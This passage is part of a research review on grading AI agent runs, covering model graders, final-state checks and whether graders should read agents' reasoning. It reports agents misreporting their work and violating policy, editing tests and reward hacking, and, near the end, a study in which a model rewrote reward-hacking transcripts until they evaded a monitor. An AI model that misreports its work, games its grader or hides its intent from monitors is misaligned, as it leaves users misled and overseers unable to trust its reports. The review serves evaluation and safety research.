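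The same graders were much better at spotting repetition. Claude 3.7 Sonnet found 95 percent of the runs with loops, with 83 percent precision, though high precision is easier to reach when just over half of all runs contain a loop. A loop appears as the same few lines repeated in the list of actions, whereas to recognise a side effect, a grader has to know what the user wanted and what each action changed.

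### Right result, wrong procedure

In τ-bench, a run passes if the database and a few required strings are right, which leaves plenty of room for bad conduct. Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, measured how much of it the passes contain. They divide an agent's actions into reading data, writing data and communicating with the user. They then compare these actions with the tool results and the policy in four ways:

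- Do the agent's statements match the data it retrieved?
- Do its statements about the policy match the policy?
- Do its actions comply with the policy?
- Did it do what it told the user it had done?

GPT-5 answered these questions for each run, with the policy, the benchmark's reference information and the full transcript in front of it. It also judged whether the agent respected the user's stated wishes and answered the user's questions. Each of the six judgments is 1 or 0, and the adjusted score multiplies them:

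adjusted success = success × c₁ × c₂ × c₃ × c₄ × c₅ × c₆

One violation therefore turns a pass into a fail. The table shows the effect on three agents, in percent.

| Agent | Domain | Passed the check | Passed with no violation | Share of passes lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Retail | 79 | 58 | 27 |
| GPT-5 | Airline | 60 | 44 | 27 |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | Retail | 61 | 27 | 56 |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | Airline | 48 | 30 | 38 |
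| Mistral-Large-3 | Retail | 68 | 16 | 76 |
| Mistral-Large-3 | Airline | 40 | 9 | 78 |

Mistral ranks above Kimi in retail on the original score but below it on the adjusted one. The adjustment lowers scores more when a model must pass a task in all four attempts. By that measure, GPT-5 passed 58 percent of the retail tasks, but only 24 percent without a violation.

Some of these violations would do real harm. In one run, an airline customer claimed to be a Gold member. GPT-5 looked up her account, which listed a regular membership, but still called her a Gold member in its note when it transferred her to a human representative. The check passed the run because the agent had made the lookup and left the database unchanged. In another run, Kimi booked the right flights but told the customer that one of them left at 5 pm instead of 11 pm.

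Cao and colleagues reviewed all 131 airline passes that GPT-5 had flagged and confirmed about 94 percent of them. Their review didn't measure how many violations GPT-5 missed, and nobody reviewed the retail flags. A bigger problem is that the adjusted score treats every violation alike. Kimi lost one pass for inventing a 48-hour free cancellation window and another for saying that basic economy tickets can't be changed without mentioning that cabin upgrades are an exception. The first could cost a customer the price of a ticket, while the second may not have mattered to anyone. Losing 78 percent of passes therefore doesn't mean that 78 percent were unsafe.

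A final-state check can miss an agent's mistake and also penalize correct behavior on the same task. In one flagged run, a customer asked to cancel a basic economy ticket, then to change it, then to add insurance. The policy allowed none of this, so GPT-5 refused each request and offered a new booking, which the policy does allow. The program playing the customer accepted the offer but ended the conversation in the same message, before GPT-5 could make the booking. The database stayed unchanged, as the check required, and the run passed. If GPT-5 had had one more turn and made the booking, the run would have failed. The check also ignored that GPT-5 had transferred the customer to a human after she had refused a transfer.

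### Forbidden changes that graders pass

The grader in Cao and colleagues' study was stricter than the check. Im used a weaker grader and a more general question on τ²-bench, a successor to τ-bench, and found the grader more lenient than the check. Two agents, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini, attempted 90 airline and retail tasks three times under each of four settings, for a total of 2,160 runs. GPT-4.1 mini then read each transcript and judged whether the run had succeeded. It repeated its verdict 98.2 percent of the time but agreed with the benchmark's check on only 56.2 percent of runs. The grader passed 929 of the 1,007 runs that the check failed, and it failed 17 of the 1,153 that the check passed.

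In a typical disagreement, an airline customer asks to cancel a reservation that the policy doesn't allow anyone to cancel. The agent cancels it anyway and the conversation ends politely. The whole-run grader passes the run, but the final-state check fails it.

Im also tested a very simple program, a commit-boundary check. It compares whether the task calls for any change to the database with whether the agent made one. The forbidden cancellation fails because the agent changed something when it should have changed nothing. A refund of the wrong amount passes because the program doesn't check what the change was.

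Im and a colleague labelled 120 of the runs without seeing any evaluator's verdict. The table compares the evaluators' verdicts with their labels for whether the agent handled the request correctly. The first three columns are percentages of all runs, weighted to represent the full 2,160. The last column covers 11 runs in which the annotators confirmed that the agent made a change when it should have made none.

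| Evaluator | Agreed with annotators | Wrongly passed | Wrongly failed | Forbidden changes passed, of 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark's check | 81.8 | 7.0 | 11.2 | 0 |
| Commit-boundary check | 76.6 | 21.6 | 1.9 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 58.4 | 39.9 | 1.8 | 11 |
| GPT-4.1 mini with policy | 62.2 | 37.8 | 0.0 | 11 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 73.7 | 13.1 | 13.2 | 6 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with policy | 58.0 | 0.0 | 42.0 | 0 |

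Nearly all of GPT-4.1 mini's errors were false passes, and giving it the policy barely helped. The stronger GPT-5.6 Sol made false passes and false failures about equally often, and it passed 6 of the 11 forbidden changes. With the policy it caught all 11, but it also failed 40 of the 55 runs that the annotators considered correct in every respect. No grader did significantly better than the commit-boundary check, which uses no model. The check has an advantage, though, because its input from the benchmark includes whether each task calls for a change.

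For the main experiment, Im cut each tool result to 600 characters and removed the middle of any transcript longer than 12,000 characters, a limit that 57 of the 120 labelled runs exceeded. This trimming doesn't seem to explain GPT-4.1 mini's errors. When it read the full transcripts, its agreement with the annotators changed by at most two percentage points, and it still passed 10 of the 11 forbidden changes without the policy and all 11 with it. GPT-5.6 Sol only read full transcripts, so we can't tell from this study whether trimming would hurt a grader that makes better use of the evidence.

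Trimming did cause problems elsewhere in the same study. In some settings, a second model had to approve each database change before the agent made it, based on a digest that kept only the first 800 characters of each message. In one retail run, the order's status appeared at character 950 of a tool result, so the digest omitted it. The second model rejected a legitimate change five times, and the run ended without the change. The effect of trimming thus depends on whether it removes a fact needed for the decision, and an average over many runs can hide that.

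The human labels limit these results in two ways. They include only eleven forbidden changes, and annotators found policy compliance hard to judge, at first agreeing on only 65 percent of runs. The annotators then adopted a narrower standard, under which a run complies if its *final state* complies, even if the agent made and corrected mistakes along the way. Even by this standard, no evaluator did significantly better than calling every run compliant, which would be right 69 percent of the time. The standard also excuses some faults that Cao and colleagues count as violations. Some of the 40 "correct" runs that GPT-5.6 Sol marked as failures may have contained such faults, in which case it was partly applying a different standard, not just making mistakes.

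### A program that checks the path

A program can also check the path itself. Elkoussy and Perez (2026), in *AgentLTL*, write rules about an agent's tool calls in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about the order of events. For example, the rule

G(search → F cite)

means that every search must eventually be followed by a citation. G stands for "always" and F for "at some later point". Each rule has a weight, and a run's compliance score is

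compliance = 1 − (weight of broken rules / weight of all rules)

The same run always gets the same score, and the score comes with a list of the broken rules. Some rules can also stop a forbidden call before the agent makes it. Others can only be checked after the run ends, because until then the agent may still add a missing citation.

In tests with artificial arithmetic tools, models' compliance scores often did not match their accuracy. DeepSeek-V4-Pro answered 94 percent of the tasks correctly with a compliance score of 0.74, while Qwen3-Next-80B scored 0.87 and answered only 43 percent correctly. DeepSeek mostly broke rules about order. Elkoussy and Perez derived their rules from one reference run per task, and they report that models sometimes made calls in parallel that the reference made one after another. Some of these violations may therefore be harmless, since a rule about the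 path, like a rule about the answer, can reject a valid run for its form.

Elkoussy and Perez also compared one of their rules with a model grader. Three models answered questions about where to find functions and classes in 16 code repositories. The rule required every name, file path and number in the answer to appear in something a tool returned. The grader, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, read the full record and judged whether it supported every claim in the answer. The rule accepted 20.9 percent of the answers and the grader 6.4 percent, so they would have agreed on about 75 percent of runs by chance. They actually agreed on 77.6 percent of the 1,917 runs, which gives a Cohen's kappa of 0.09.

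A known weakness of the rule is that refusals pass automatically, because they contain no names to look up. Elkoussy and Perez conclude that the grader accepts only answers that satisfy the rule, and rejects some of those too. Their figures don't fit this conclusion. If it were true, the grader and the rule would have agreed on 85.5 percent of the runs, but their actual agreement implies that about six in ten of the answers the grader accepted had broken the rule. The two were therefore largely measuring different things, and without human labels we can't tell which was more accurate.

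The compliance score can also serve as a training reward. Elkoussy and Perez trained a 4-billion-parameter model with a reward based half on compliance and half on the answer and similarity to the reference run. Correct answers on their benchmark rose from 13 to 57 percent, and compliance rose from 0.56 to 0.78. Because the reward combined these measures, the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the rules.

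### Which method suits which job

A final-state check is the better choice when a task has one right result that an expert can specify in full, and when developers will run the task often enough to justify the work of writing the check. The basic WorkArena tasks meet both conditions. Comparing the whole database is also the most dependable way to catch changes the agent should not have made. If nobody can specify the full result, developers may still be able to say which kinds of request call for a change at all, which is enough for a commit-boundary check.

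Rules about the steps an agent takes suit requirements that people can state exactly, such as verifying a customer's identity before issuing a refund. They work poorly for tasks with many legitimate ways to do them, and someone who knows the work has to write them.

Whole-run grades are most useful where the other methods have nothing to compare the run with. Open-ended web research has too many acceptable answers for a fixed rule, and a live support desk has no reference answer for the next customer's request. If an agent tells a customer a false departure time, the database doesn't change, so only a grader that reads the conversation will find the error. The evidence favours asking a strong model specific questions about the agent's conduct over asking only whether the run succeeded, though no study here compared the two directly.

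Developers who use such grades to compare agents need human labels for runs by each agent, because a grader's errors can change with the agent. Li found that on coding tasks, graders that saw only the finished patch accepted more failed patches from more capable agents. Correcting a new agent's score with error rates measured on its predecessor increased the average error in the comparison from 3.8 to 19.5 percentage points.

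Using a check and a grader together helps most in selecting runs to train on. A developer can keep only the runs that both accept, since losing some good runs does little harm. The same rule would badly understate an agent's success rate, because it would count a good run as a failure if either one rejected it. For an accurate rate, people can review the runs on which the two disagree. The amount of work depends on the grader. With GPT-4.1 mini in Im's study, reviewers would have had to read 44 percent of all runs.

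## What do model graders respond to when they read a run?

A model grader's errors can depend on which agent it grades and which model does the grading, so developers need to know what in a transcript changes the score. Most graders write out their reasons before giving a score, but those reasons may omit what influenced the score.

Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Who Never Admits*, asked six models to choose the better of two answers and briefly explain why. They labelled one answer as written in 1950 and the other in 2025, then swapped the labels. On factual questions, GPT-4o chose the first answer 30 percentage points more often when it had the newer date, and it never mentioned the dates. On creative writing, Claude 3 Haiku's choices shifted by 71 points, and it never mentioned the dates either. Two other models mentioned the dates in about half of their explanations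 on the factual questions, but their choices still shifted by more than 30 points. A cue can therefore affect a model's choice whether or not the model mentions it.

These are older models, and they compared single answers rather than agent runs. The prompt also asked for a concise reason, so the models had little room to list every influence. But the experiment shows that changing only one thing and comparing the verdicts is a better method than reading the models' reasons.

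### Comparing each fault with its clean original

Mohammadi applied this method to agent runs in the simulated support desk described earlier. The test set has 400 runs, 100 of them clean and 50 with each of six faults. A program made each faulty run by changing one step of a clean run, called its clean parent, and replaying the result. For 251 of the 300 faulty runs, the clean parent was also among the graded runs, so Mohammadi could calculate the grader's *paired discrimination*:

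Δ = share of faulty runs flagged − share of their clean parents flagged

A grader scores +1 if it flags every fault and no clean parent, and 0 if it flags both equally often, however many faults it flags. The table compares a reply-only judge with a grader that saw every step and had instructions to check each one. Both used the same 14-billion-parameter model.

| Fault | Reply-only: faults flagged | Reply-only: Δ | Step check: faults flagged | Step check: Δ |
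|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looked up the order again instead of the policy | 34% | 0 | 100% | +1.00 |
| Requested the policy for an invented product | 34% | 0 | 100% | +1.00 |
| Refunded without the eligibility check | 74% | 0 | 100% | +1.00 |
| Refunded a sum other than the authorised one | 76% | 0 | 100% | +1.00 |
| Stopped before acting | 100% | +0.66 | 96% | +0.96 |
| Added an invented promise to the reply | 50% | +0.16 | 18% | +0.18 |

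The reply-only judge can't detect the first four faults, since they leave its input unchanged, yet it flags runs with some of them twice as often as runs with others. This is because the program could insert the two faults with the higher rates only in runs with a refund, which the judge tended to flag anyway. It flagged 13 of the 17 clean runs that ended in a full refund, but none of the 50 clean runs in which the agent correctly refused to refund an order that was too old, non-refundable or someone else's.

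The last row shows that recall, the share of faults flagged, can also rank two graders wrongly. The reply-only judge flagged 50 percent of the invented promises and the step checker only 18 percent, but their paired discrimination was about the same. The reply-only judge would have raised most of its extra flags without the promise. In an extreme case, an 8-billion-parameter model with the step-checking instructions flagged 397 of the 400 runs, which gave it 99 percent recall and paired discrimination of about zero.

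### The evidence and the question

The two graders in the table differed both in what they saw and in what the prompt asked. Mohammadi separated these by running all four combinations on the same model, this time with a graded parent for every fault. These are the values of Δ for the 200 faults that leave the reply unchanged:

| What the model saw | Asked to judge the reply | Asked to check each step |
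|---|---|---|
| Request and reply | 0 | −0.01 |
| Every step as well | +0.69 | +1.00 |

The model needed to see the steps, since no instruction can help it find a fault it has no evidence of. But its instructions also affected which faults it reported. When the model saw every step but was told to report a fault only if the reply gave a reason, it flagged all 100 refunds that skipped the eligibility check or paid the wrong sum, but only 32 of the 50 requests for an invented product's policy and 6 of the 50 repeated order lookups. It flagged none of the clean parents.

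The faults the grader missed never changed the refund, so it may have responded more to steps with consequences. But it also flagged all 25 skipped checks in which the customer still received the right sum, so consequences can't be the whole explanation. A skipped check before a payment may be easier to detect than a second lookup of the same order. Whatever the reason, a developer who gives a grader the full transcript but asks only whether the agent handled the request well may lose part of the benefit of including it.

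### Promises in the reply

Neither instruction made the grader reliably catch invented promises. Of the four in the test, it reliably caught one, about a 10-euro voucher, and nearly always missed the other three, about a replacement, a cancelled subscription and a courier. The prompt required the reply to assert only what the agent's observations supported. In one run, the agent claimed to have cancelled a subscription that appeared nowhere in the transcript. The grader went through all six steps, concluded that the agent had followed the procedure, and called the run clean with 92 percent confidence.

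A keyword search found that 39 of the grader's 41 written reasons for missed promises discussed the reply, and 11 named the invented content and accepted it. A reader could easily conclude from those reasons that the grader had checked the reply. Asking the model to judge the reply, with every step in view, raised Δ on these faults only from +0.18 to +0.26, which could be chance. A majority vote of three gradings didn't help either. For 32 of the 42 promises the vote missed, none of the three gradings had flagged the run.

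### From a test set to real traffic

Three quarters of Mohammadi's runs contain a fault, far more than most support desks would see. If only 5 percent of runs were faulty, 1,000 runs would include 50 with a fault and 950 without. Precision is the share of flagged runs that have a fault.

The reply-only judge flagged 61 percent of faults and 33 percent of clean runs. In a batch of 1,000 runs with 50 faulty ones, it would flag about 31 faulty runs and 314 clean ones, a precision of 9 percent. The step checker flagged 86 percent of faults and none of the 100 clean runs, so in the same batch it would flag 43 faulty runs with 100 percent precision. But its true false-alarm rate could be as high as 3.6 percent, the top of the 95 percent confidence interval. At that rate it would also flag about 34 clean runs, and its precision would fall to about 55 percent. A hundred clean runs are too few to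 show that a grader is ready for real traffic.

The step checker also did worse on faults that nobody had inserted. Mohammadi had the 14-billion-parameter model work the support desk itself for 60 runs, and a program found faults in 13, all of them early stops. The step checker flagged 6 of the 13, compared with 44 of the 50 inserted early stops in the same session. In the inserted cases, the agent told the customer it was still looking into the request. In the seven cases the step checker missed, the agent's reply read as though it had resolved the request.

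All of these results come from one simulated environment and two small models. The reply-only judge's zero on faults that leave the reply unchanged is the only result that applies to every model, because the judge sees the same input with or without the fault. Larger models may be much better at checking promises.

### Screenshots and interface data

Graders of phone and computer agents have to work from images. In *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation*, Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026) collected 931 runs by four Android agents and had people label each one as a success or a failure. They tested six grading methods with five models each, and the 30 resulting graders agreed with the human labels on 76 to 91 percent of runs. In the simplest method, which was one of the best, the model received the list of actions with a sample of screenshots and gave a verdict.

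The table below shows how accurate this simple method was with different numbers and sizes of screenshots. Each row uses roughly the same total number of pixels.

| Maximum screenshots per run | Size of each | Qwen2.5-VL-72B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Full | 83.8% | 87.1% |
| 16 | 1/4 | 86.5% | 91.2% |
| 48 | 1/16 | 85.6% | 90.6% |
| 192 | 1/64 | 82.3% | 86.6% |

Wang and colleagues' data suggest that the legibility of screenshots matters at least as much as their number, which they call the most important design choice. Only 12 of the 931 runs had more than 48 screenshots, so the last two rows mostly compare the same images at two sizes, and shrinking the images lowered the result by three to four points. In another test, GPT-5-mini was still right on 89.6 percent of runs with at most eight screenshots. A grader apparently needs a few legible screenshots from the run and gains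 little from more.

Adding interface data (the phone's own list of the buttons, text and menus on the screen) to three screenshots barely changed the graders' accuracy. Qwen's rose by 0.3 points and GPT-5-mini's fell by 0.4.

Wang and colleagues also studied the runs that were misjudged by at least four of the five methods they had adapted from earlier benchmarks. With GPT-5-mini, the most common problem was what they call last-frame anchoring. The agent completed the task partway through and then moved to another screen, and the graders marked the run as a failure because the last screen didn't show the result. Some of these methods rely on the last screenshot, but at least two of the others must also have misjudged each run, so missing images can't fully explain the errors. The classification relied partly on the graders' written reasons, which makes it weaker evidence than the comparisons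 in the table.

### Confident runs without evidence

A grader might also reward confident writing instead of work. An, Jang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *AgentVidBench* on agents that answer questions about videos. Their grader, Claude Opus 4.7, reads the run and a list of three to seven pieces of evidence needed to answer the question, but it doesn't see the correct answer. It rates up to five aspects of the run, such as whether the agent found the evidence and whether the conclusion follows from it, and the average becomes a score from 0 to 1.

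For 50 questions, An and colleagues wrote fake runs that confidently stated the right answer and gave plausible general reasoning, but contained no tool calls or observations. These scored 0.096 on average, while real runs on the same questions scored 0.758, and no fake run scored as high as any real one. In a second test, they took real runs and deleted everything that supported one piece of evidence, including later mentions of it. The score fell by 0.41 on average, and in 73 percent of cases the grader also lowered its rating for that piece of evidence.

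The grader was clearly responding to evidence, but it had a list of what to look for, which most graders don't have. The fake runs were also easy to catch because they contained no observations. An and colleagues acknowledge that a grader with only the transcript can't reliably detect a run written by someone who already knows the answer and invents every required observation.

There is much less evidence on whether graders prefer longer runs. KC (2026) designed a test in *BabelJudge* that pads a run with repeated steps and asks a grader to compare it with the original. Other tests corrupt or remove an argument, which is a value the agent passes to a tool, such as an order number. But KC published results only for written answers. There, a 7-billion-parameter model preferred the padded version in 3 of 40 English comparisons (7.5 percent) and 10 of 40 Hindi ones (25 percent). Mohammadi's invented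 product is a kind of wrong argument, and whether the grader caught it depended on the instructions. None of these studies measured how padding affects a run's grade.

### A false note from an expert

In practice, graders often receive more than the run itself, such as a cheaper model's screening result or a reviewer's comment. In *Grounded but Not Immune*, Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when this extra information is wrong. Their graders could run code, query databases or search the web to check the agent's work. The test covered about 980 runs from five datasets: three parts of AJ-Bench, the command-line tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.0, and the programming tasks of SWE-bench Verified.

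Each grader judged every run three times, and Brown and colleagues took the majority verdict. They then repeated the grading with a note in the prompt that contradicted that verdict. For a run the grader had passed, the note said that a domain expert had reviewed it and confidently determined that the agent had left some requirements unmet. The table shows how often the note overturned a correct verdict, and how accurate each grader would be if a false note contradicted every correct verdict.

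| Grader | Accuracy without a note | Correct verdicts overturned | Accuracy with false notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.3% | 38% | 47.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 74.7% | 11% | 66.8% |
| Qwen3-235B | 72.1% | 24% | 54.9% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 70.5% | 28% | 50.5% |

The grader that was most accurate without notes was the least accurate with them. Sonnet's low figure may be partly due to the choice of runs. Sonnet was the agent in the Terminal-Bench and SWE-bench runs, which make up more than half of the total, and it may have been more confident about its own work. On the other three datasets, Sonnet reversed 21 percent of its correct verdicts when given the note.

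In one run, the agent had to add 200 customer records to a database. Without the expert's note, Sonnet checked the database and passed the run with 99 percent confidence. With the note, Sonnet confirmed that all 200 records were there, but failed the run because the expert had said so. A panel of three models compared the gradings with and without the note, and judged that in 67 to 75 percent of the two Claude graders' reversals, the grader found the right answer and then deferred to the expert. The other two graders more often stopped looking early or made up a reason.

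A grader that is right about three quarters of the time should give some weight to a confident expert, and the note sometimes corrected a wrong first verdict. The reversals are still worrying because these graders could check the facts themselves and often did. The exact rates are less certain because the main comparison doesn't include a second round of grading without the note. Some close verdicts would have changed anyway, just as Mohammadi's reply-only judge would have flagged many runs without a fault.

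The wording of the note made a large difference. In a related test, Sonnet marked which types of error a failed run contained. When told in a note that certain errors were present, it marked 46 to 65 percent of the types it had previously left unmarked, compared with 22 to 24 percent when only asked to check for them. Notes from a human expert had more influence than notes from another model, and "definitely" had nearly three times the effect of "possibly". Even notes from a reviewer who admitted to only skimming the run overturned an average of 11 percent of correct verdicts, compared with 31 percent for notes from the confident expert. Placing the note in the middle of the transcript roughly halved its effect. The remaining effect matters because the agent writes much of the transcript.

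The best remedy was one sentence telling the grader that earlier reviews might be wrong and that it should reach its own conclusion. With that sentence, Sonnet reversed 5 percent of correct verdicts instead of 18 percent, but the note also corrected only 12 percent of wrong verdicts instead of 30 percent. Requiring Sonnet to cite evidence for each requirement lowered the harmful reversals only to 16 percent. This is consistent with the explanation that Sonnet was deferring to the note, since a grader that already has the right evidence gains little from having to cite it.

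### The same runs under different graders

Graders also disagree when nobody changes the run or adds a note. Zunic, a co-founder of the browser-agent company Browser Use, reports one of the company's own experiments in *The Benchmark Behind the Benchmark*. Eleven graders, each using a different model, judged the same 104 finished runs. They unanimously passed 48 and unanimously failed 9, but split on the other 47. The strictest grader passed 62.5 percent of the runs, and the most lenient passed 83.7 percent.

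Some of these splits come from the task rather than from graders misreading the run. In one run, the agent had to open a recommended page on a site and report how many followers one of the page's top contributors had. The recommended pages required a login, so the agent used a public page and reported the correct number for a contributor there. Five graders passed the run and six failed it. They had the same facts but disagreed about whether the substitute page was acceptable.

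Zunic recommends asking for a score from 0 to 100 instead of a pass-or-fail verdict. Across four gradings of the same runs that differed only in a setting that shouldn't matter, the pass rate varied by 20 points while the average score varied by half a point. A small change in a borderline score can turn a pass into a fail, so verdicts amplify noise. But an average can stay nearly the same while individual scores move in opposite directions, so a stable average doesn't show that each run's score is reliable. Browser Use has human labels for all 104 runs, but Zunic doesn't say which grader agreed with them best.

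The phone-agent study, which had human labels, found that models differ in whether they more often fail good runs or pass bad ones. Among the runs that nearly every grading method got wrong, the graders using GPT-5-mini wrongly failed 30 and wrongly passed 18. Those using Qwen2.5-VL wrongly failed 7 and wrongly passed 71, often when the agent had done only part of the task or ignored a condition such as "nearest".

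Wang and colleagues also used some of these graders to train a phone agent. On the easier tasks of AndroidWorld, a benchmark of Android tasks, the best version of the agent succeeded 45.4 percent of the time with rewards from GPT-5-mini, 42.6 percent with GPT-5.2 and 39.9 percent with Qwen. It reached 54.6 percent with rewards from the benchmark's own check, which had an advantage because it also measured the final success rate. GPT-5.2 and Qwen were equally accurate as graders, but GPT-5.2 was stricter, with a precision of 93.7 percent compared with 80.2 percent for Qwen. The difference between their agents is only weak evidence that a strict grader trains a better agent than a lenient one, because the two agents did equally well on the full set of tasks at the end of training.

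Verdicts also seem to be less stable when the grader has little evidence. After an update to the software that ran Mohammadi's model, the reply-only judge changed its verdict on 111 of 400 runs, although the model and prompt content stayed the same. The step checker changed its verdict on only 8, all in the two fault types that alter the reply.

### Effects that recur

The effect with the broadest support is that some models grade more strictly than others. It appears in Browser Use's web runs, the Android runs, and Im's customer-service runs, where GPT-4.1 mini passed nearly everything and GPT-5.6 Sol, given the policy, failed most of the good runs. If a developer replaces the model behind a grader, the agent's measured success rate may therefore change even when the agent performs no differently. Regrading a fixed set of old runs with both models would reveal this.

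Several studies also suggest that graders check actions more reliably than claims. Mohammadi's step checker caught every faulty tool call but accepted most invented promises. Xue and colleagues left the agent's reply out of WebJudge because false claims in it misled the grader. An and colleagues' grader did much better at noticing missing support, but it had a list of the evidence to look for. A separate check that searches the transcript for support for each claim in the reply might therefore help, though Mohammadi didn't test one.

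Only one study of agent runs supports the claim that model graders defer to a stated verdict, but it found the effect in all four models and all five datasets. Marioriyad and colleagues similarly found that models prefer written answers labelled as an expert's. When one grader screens runs for another, teams can avoid the problem by withholding the first verdict until the second grader has given its own.

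## Does showing the grader the agent's reasoning help or mislead it?

Most agents write out their reasoning before each action, and designers of graders disagree about whether to use it. The graders in AgentRewardBench read it, while WebJudge ignores it and VAGEN leaves out the agent's plans. The right choice depends on what the grade is for. If a developer wants to know whether a finished run succeeded, the reasoning is more evidence, and a grader that trusts it too much misgrades that run. If the grade is a reward in training, the agent can also raise its grade through what it writes, which affects how later versions write.

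### What the text can tell a grader

Actions and screens show what an agent did but often not why. Suppose the agent in the refund example opens a second customer's account before paying anyone. This looks like a breach of privacy, but the agent might have written in its reasoning that two customers share a name and that it was checking it had the right one.

The agent's reasoning can also reveal a bad intention behind an ordinary action. An agent that edits a test file may be repairing the test or changing it to pass no matter what the code does. OpenAI found that reasoning models often state such plans openly, even writing "Let's hack", and that a second model can flag these passages. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (December 2025) states that monitoring the reasoning can be far more effective than monitoring actions and outputs alone.

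However, the reasoning text is written by the agent being graded, unlike a screenshot, which comes from the environment. As Anthropic points out, nothing in particular guarantees that a model's written reasoning matches the process that produced its answer. Even if it does match, it can be wrong about the world because the agent misread a page. A grader can check a statement about a page against a screenshot, and a statement about an action against the list of actions. It can check a stated reason only by seeing whether the agent's other actions fit it.

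A grader should also be careful about what it infers when the agent's reasoning doesn't mention something. In an April 2026 risk report on its model Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic says it has little confidence that any leading model describes its reasoning completely. It does argue that a model can't reason about a topic in many successive steps without writing about it, because the model needs the written text to carry each step to the next. A transcript with no sign of a scheme is therefore some evidence against an elaborate one, but hardly any against a skipped eligibility check, which takes no planning.

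### Graders that believe the agent

Lù and colleagues found several cases in which a GPT-4o grader repeated an agent's false account. In one, the user asked for the product page of the item in the second row and second column. The agent opened the second item in the first row but said in its reasoning that this was the right item, and the grader wrote that the agent had reached the correct page. In another, the agent had to filter a list by a unique ID. It failed several times and then wrote that it had succeeded, although no filter was in place, and the grader passed that run too.

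The first agent had misread the screen, and Lù and colleagues note that a grader without the screenshots can't easily detect such a mistake. The second agent's account contradicted its own failed attempts, so a grader that compared the two could have caught the error. A grader can also misjudge a run without being given false reasoning. When a user asked an agent to buy the cheapest cereal with a character on the box, the agent put it in the cart and correctly reported that it had found the cereal, but the grader wrote that the agent had purchased it. Lù and colleagues don't say how often each kind of error occurred.

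These cases don't show that the text caused the errors, since the graders might have passed the same runs without it. *GAMING THE JUDGE* (2026) provides stronger evidence. It changed only the reasoning text in 800 web runs, keeping the actions and screens fixed. False positives rose sharply, and warning the graders not to trust the text reduced the effect without removing it.

### How much honest reasoning text helps

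The phone-agent study by Wang and colleagues measured how the agent's unaltered reasoning text affects grading accuracy. Each grader received the list of actions and three full-size screenshots, with or without the reasoning text and the phone's interface data. The table shows the percentage of the 931 runs that each grader judged correctly.

| Added to the actions and three screenshots | Qwen2.5-VL-72B | GPT-5-mini |
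|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 83.8 | 87.1 |
| Reasoning text | 83.8 | 88.8 |
| Interface data | 84.1 | 86.7 |
| Both | 84.1 | 89.9 |

Adding the reasoning text made no difference to Qwen's accuracy and raised GPT-5-mini's by 1.7 points, or about 16 runs. Replacing the three screenshots with 16 smaller ones helped both models more than the text did. Wang and colleagues conclude that a grader with enough screenshots doesn't need the extra information, but the text comparison used only three screenshots, so it doesn't show whether the text would help a grader that has 16.

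*GAMING THE JUDGE* found a larger benefit on web tasks. When the researchers hid the original reasoning text, the graders' recall fell by up to 13 points, probably because they could no longer tell what some actions were for. The two results are compatible because a grader without the text might reject more good runs but also pass fewer bad ones, which would leave its accuracy about the same.

Both studies may also overstate how much the agent's reasoning helps a grader. The people who labelled the phone runs could see that reasoning, and so could the experts who labelled AgentRewardBench, which supplied 300 of the 800 web runs. If the reasoning convinced a labeller that a failed run had succeeded, a grader misled by the same reasoning would be counted as correct.

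### Checking each claim

*GAMING THE JUDGE* calls for graders that verify an agent's claims against the observations, but it doesn't test one. Such a grader would list the claims on which the verdict depends, such as "the filter is on", and check each against the screen or tool result that should show whether it is true. It would judge the run by what it had confirmed and use the agent's stated reasons only as hints about where to look. Microsoft's Universal Verifier does part of this by comparing the agent's account with the screenshots.

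Some of an agent's claims may be true even though the transcript doesn't confirm them. For example, the agent may have saved a setting on a page that shows no confirmation, or the grader's input may be missing the only useful screenshot. If the grader treats unconfirmed claims as false, it rejects valid runs, but if it accepts them, an agent can get credit for claims it invented. The grader can also abstain, but then someone else has to review the run.

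In *GAMING THE JUDGE*, simpler defences such as hiding the text or giving a strong warning made graders up to 30 to 40 percent less likely to change a correct "failure" to "success", but also lowered recall on successful runs by 10 to 20 points. *GAMING THE JUDGE* concludes that these defences mostly made graders stricter rather than better at distinguishing real progress from false progress. A claim-by-claim check could do better because it gives the grader a reason to reject one run and accept another, but it will also reject valid runs where evidence is missing.

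### When the text earns reward

In training, a developer can't make the reasoning text harmless just by telling the grader to score only the actions. Write the grade as G(g, o, r, a), where g is the goal and o, r and a are all the observations, reasoning text and actions in the run. The text affects the reward if there is some other text r′ for which

G(g, o, r′, a) ≠ G(g, o, r, a)

In that case, two runs with identical conduct can receive different rewards, and training favours whichever text scores higher, whether or not it is true. The fixed-actions experiment shows that current graders often score identical conduct differently.

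Some developers might want to reward the agent's reasoning deliberately. An agent that plans to delete a failing test has already shown a problem, even if it runs out of time before doing it. A grader that reads the plan can penalise it, while a check of only the final state would miss it. Rewarding sound reasoning can also reduce how often an agent reaches a right answer through bad reasoning, as in the arithmetic experiments by Uesato and colleagues.

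The argument against showing the grader the agent's reasoning is that the agent may learn to write better-looking text without behaving better. OpenAI warns that models can learn to hide their intent and continue to misbehave when their reasoning is strongly supervised. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025), a position paper by researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organisations, calls readable reasoning a "new and fragile opportunity" for safety. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) lists changes to training rewards among the ways developers could lose this opportunity.

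A test in Anthropic's April report suggests how this could happen. The researchers took transcripts of reward hacking that a monitoring model reliably caught and had Mythos Preview rewrite them to avoid detection. With one attempt per transcript, none of the hacks fell below the threshold for a severe issue. With up to 50 attempts and access to the monitor's reasoning, about 40 percent did. Anthropic considers the second condition unrealistically hard because it doesn't train its models against this monitor. Training against the monitor would give a model many attempts to find text that the monitor accepts, although the model would learn less from a reward than from the monitor's written reasoning.

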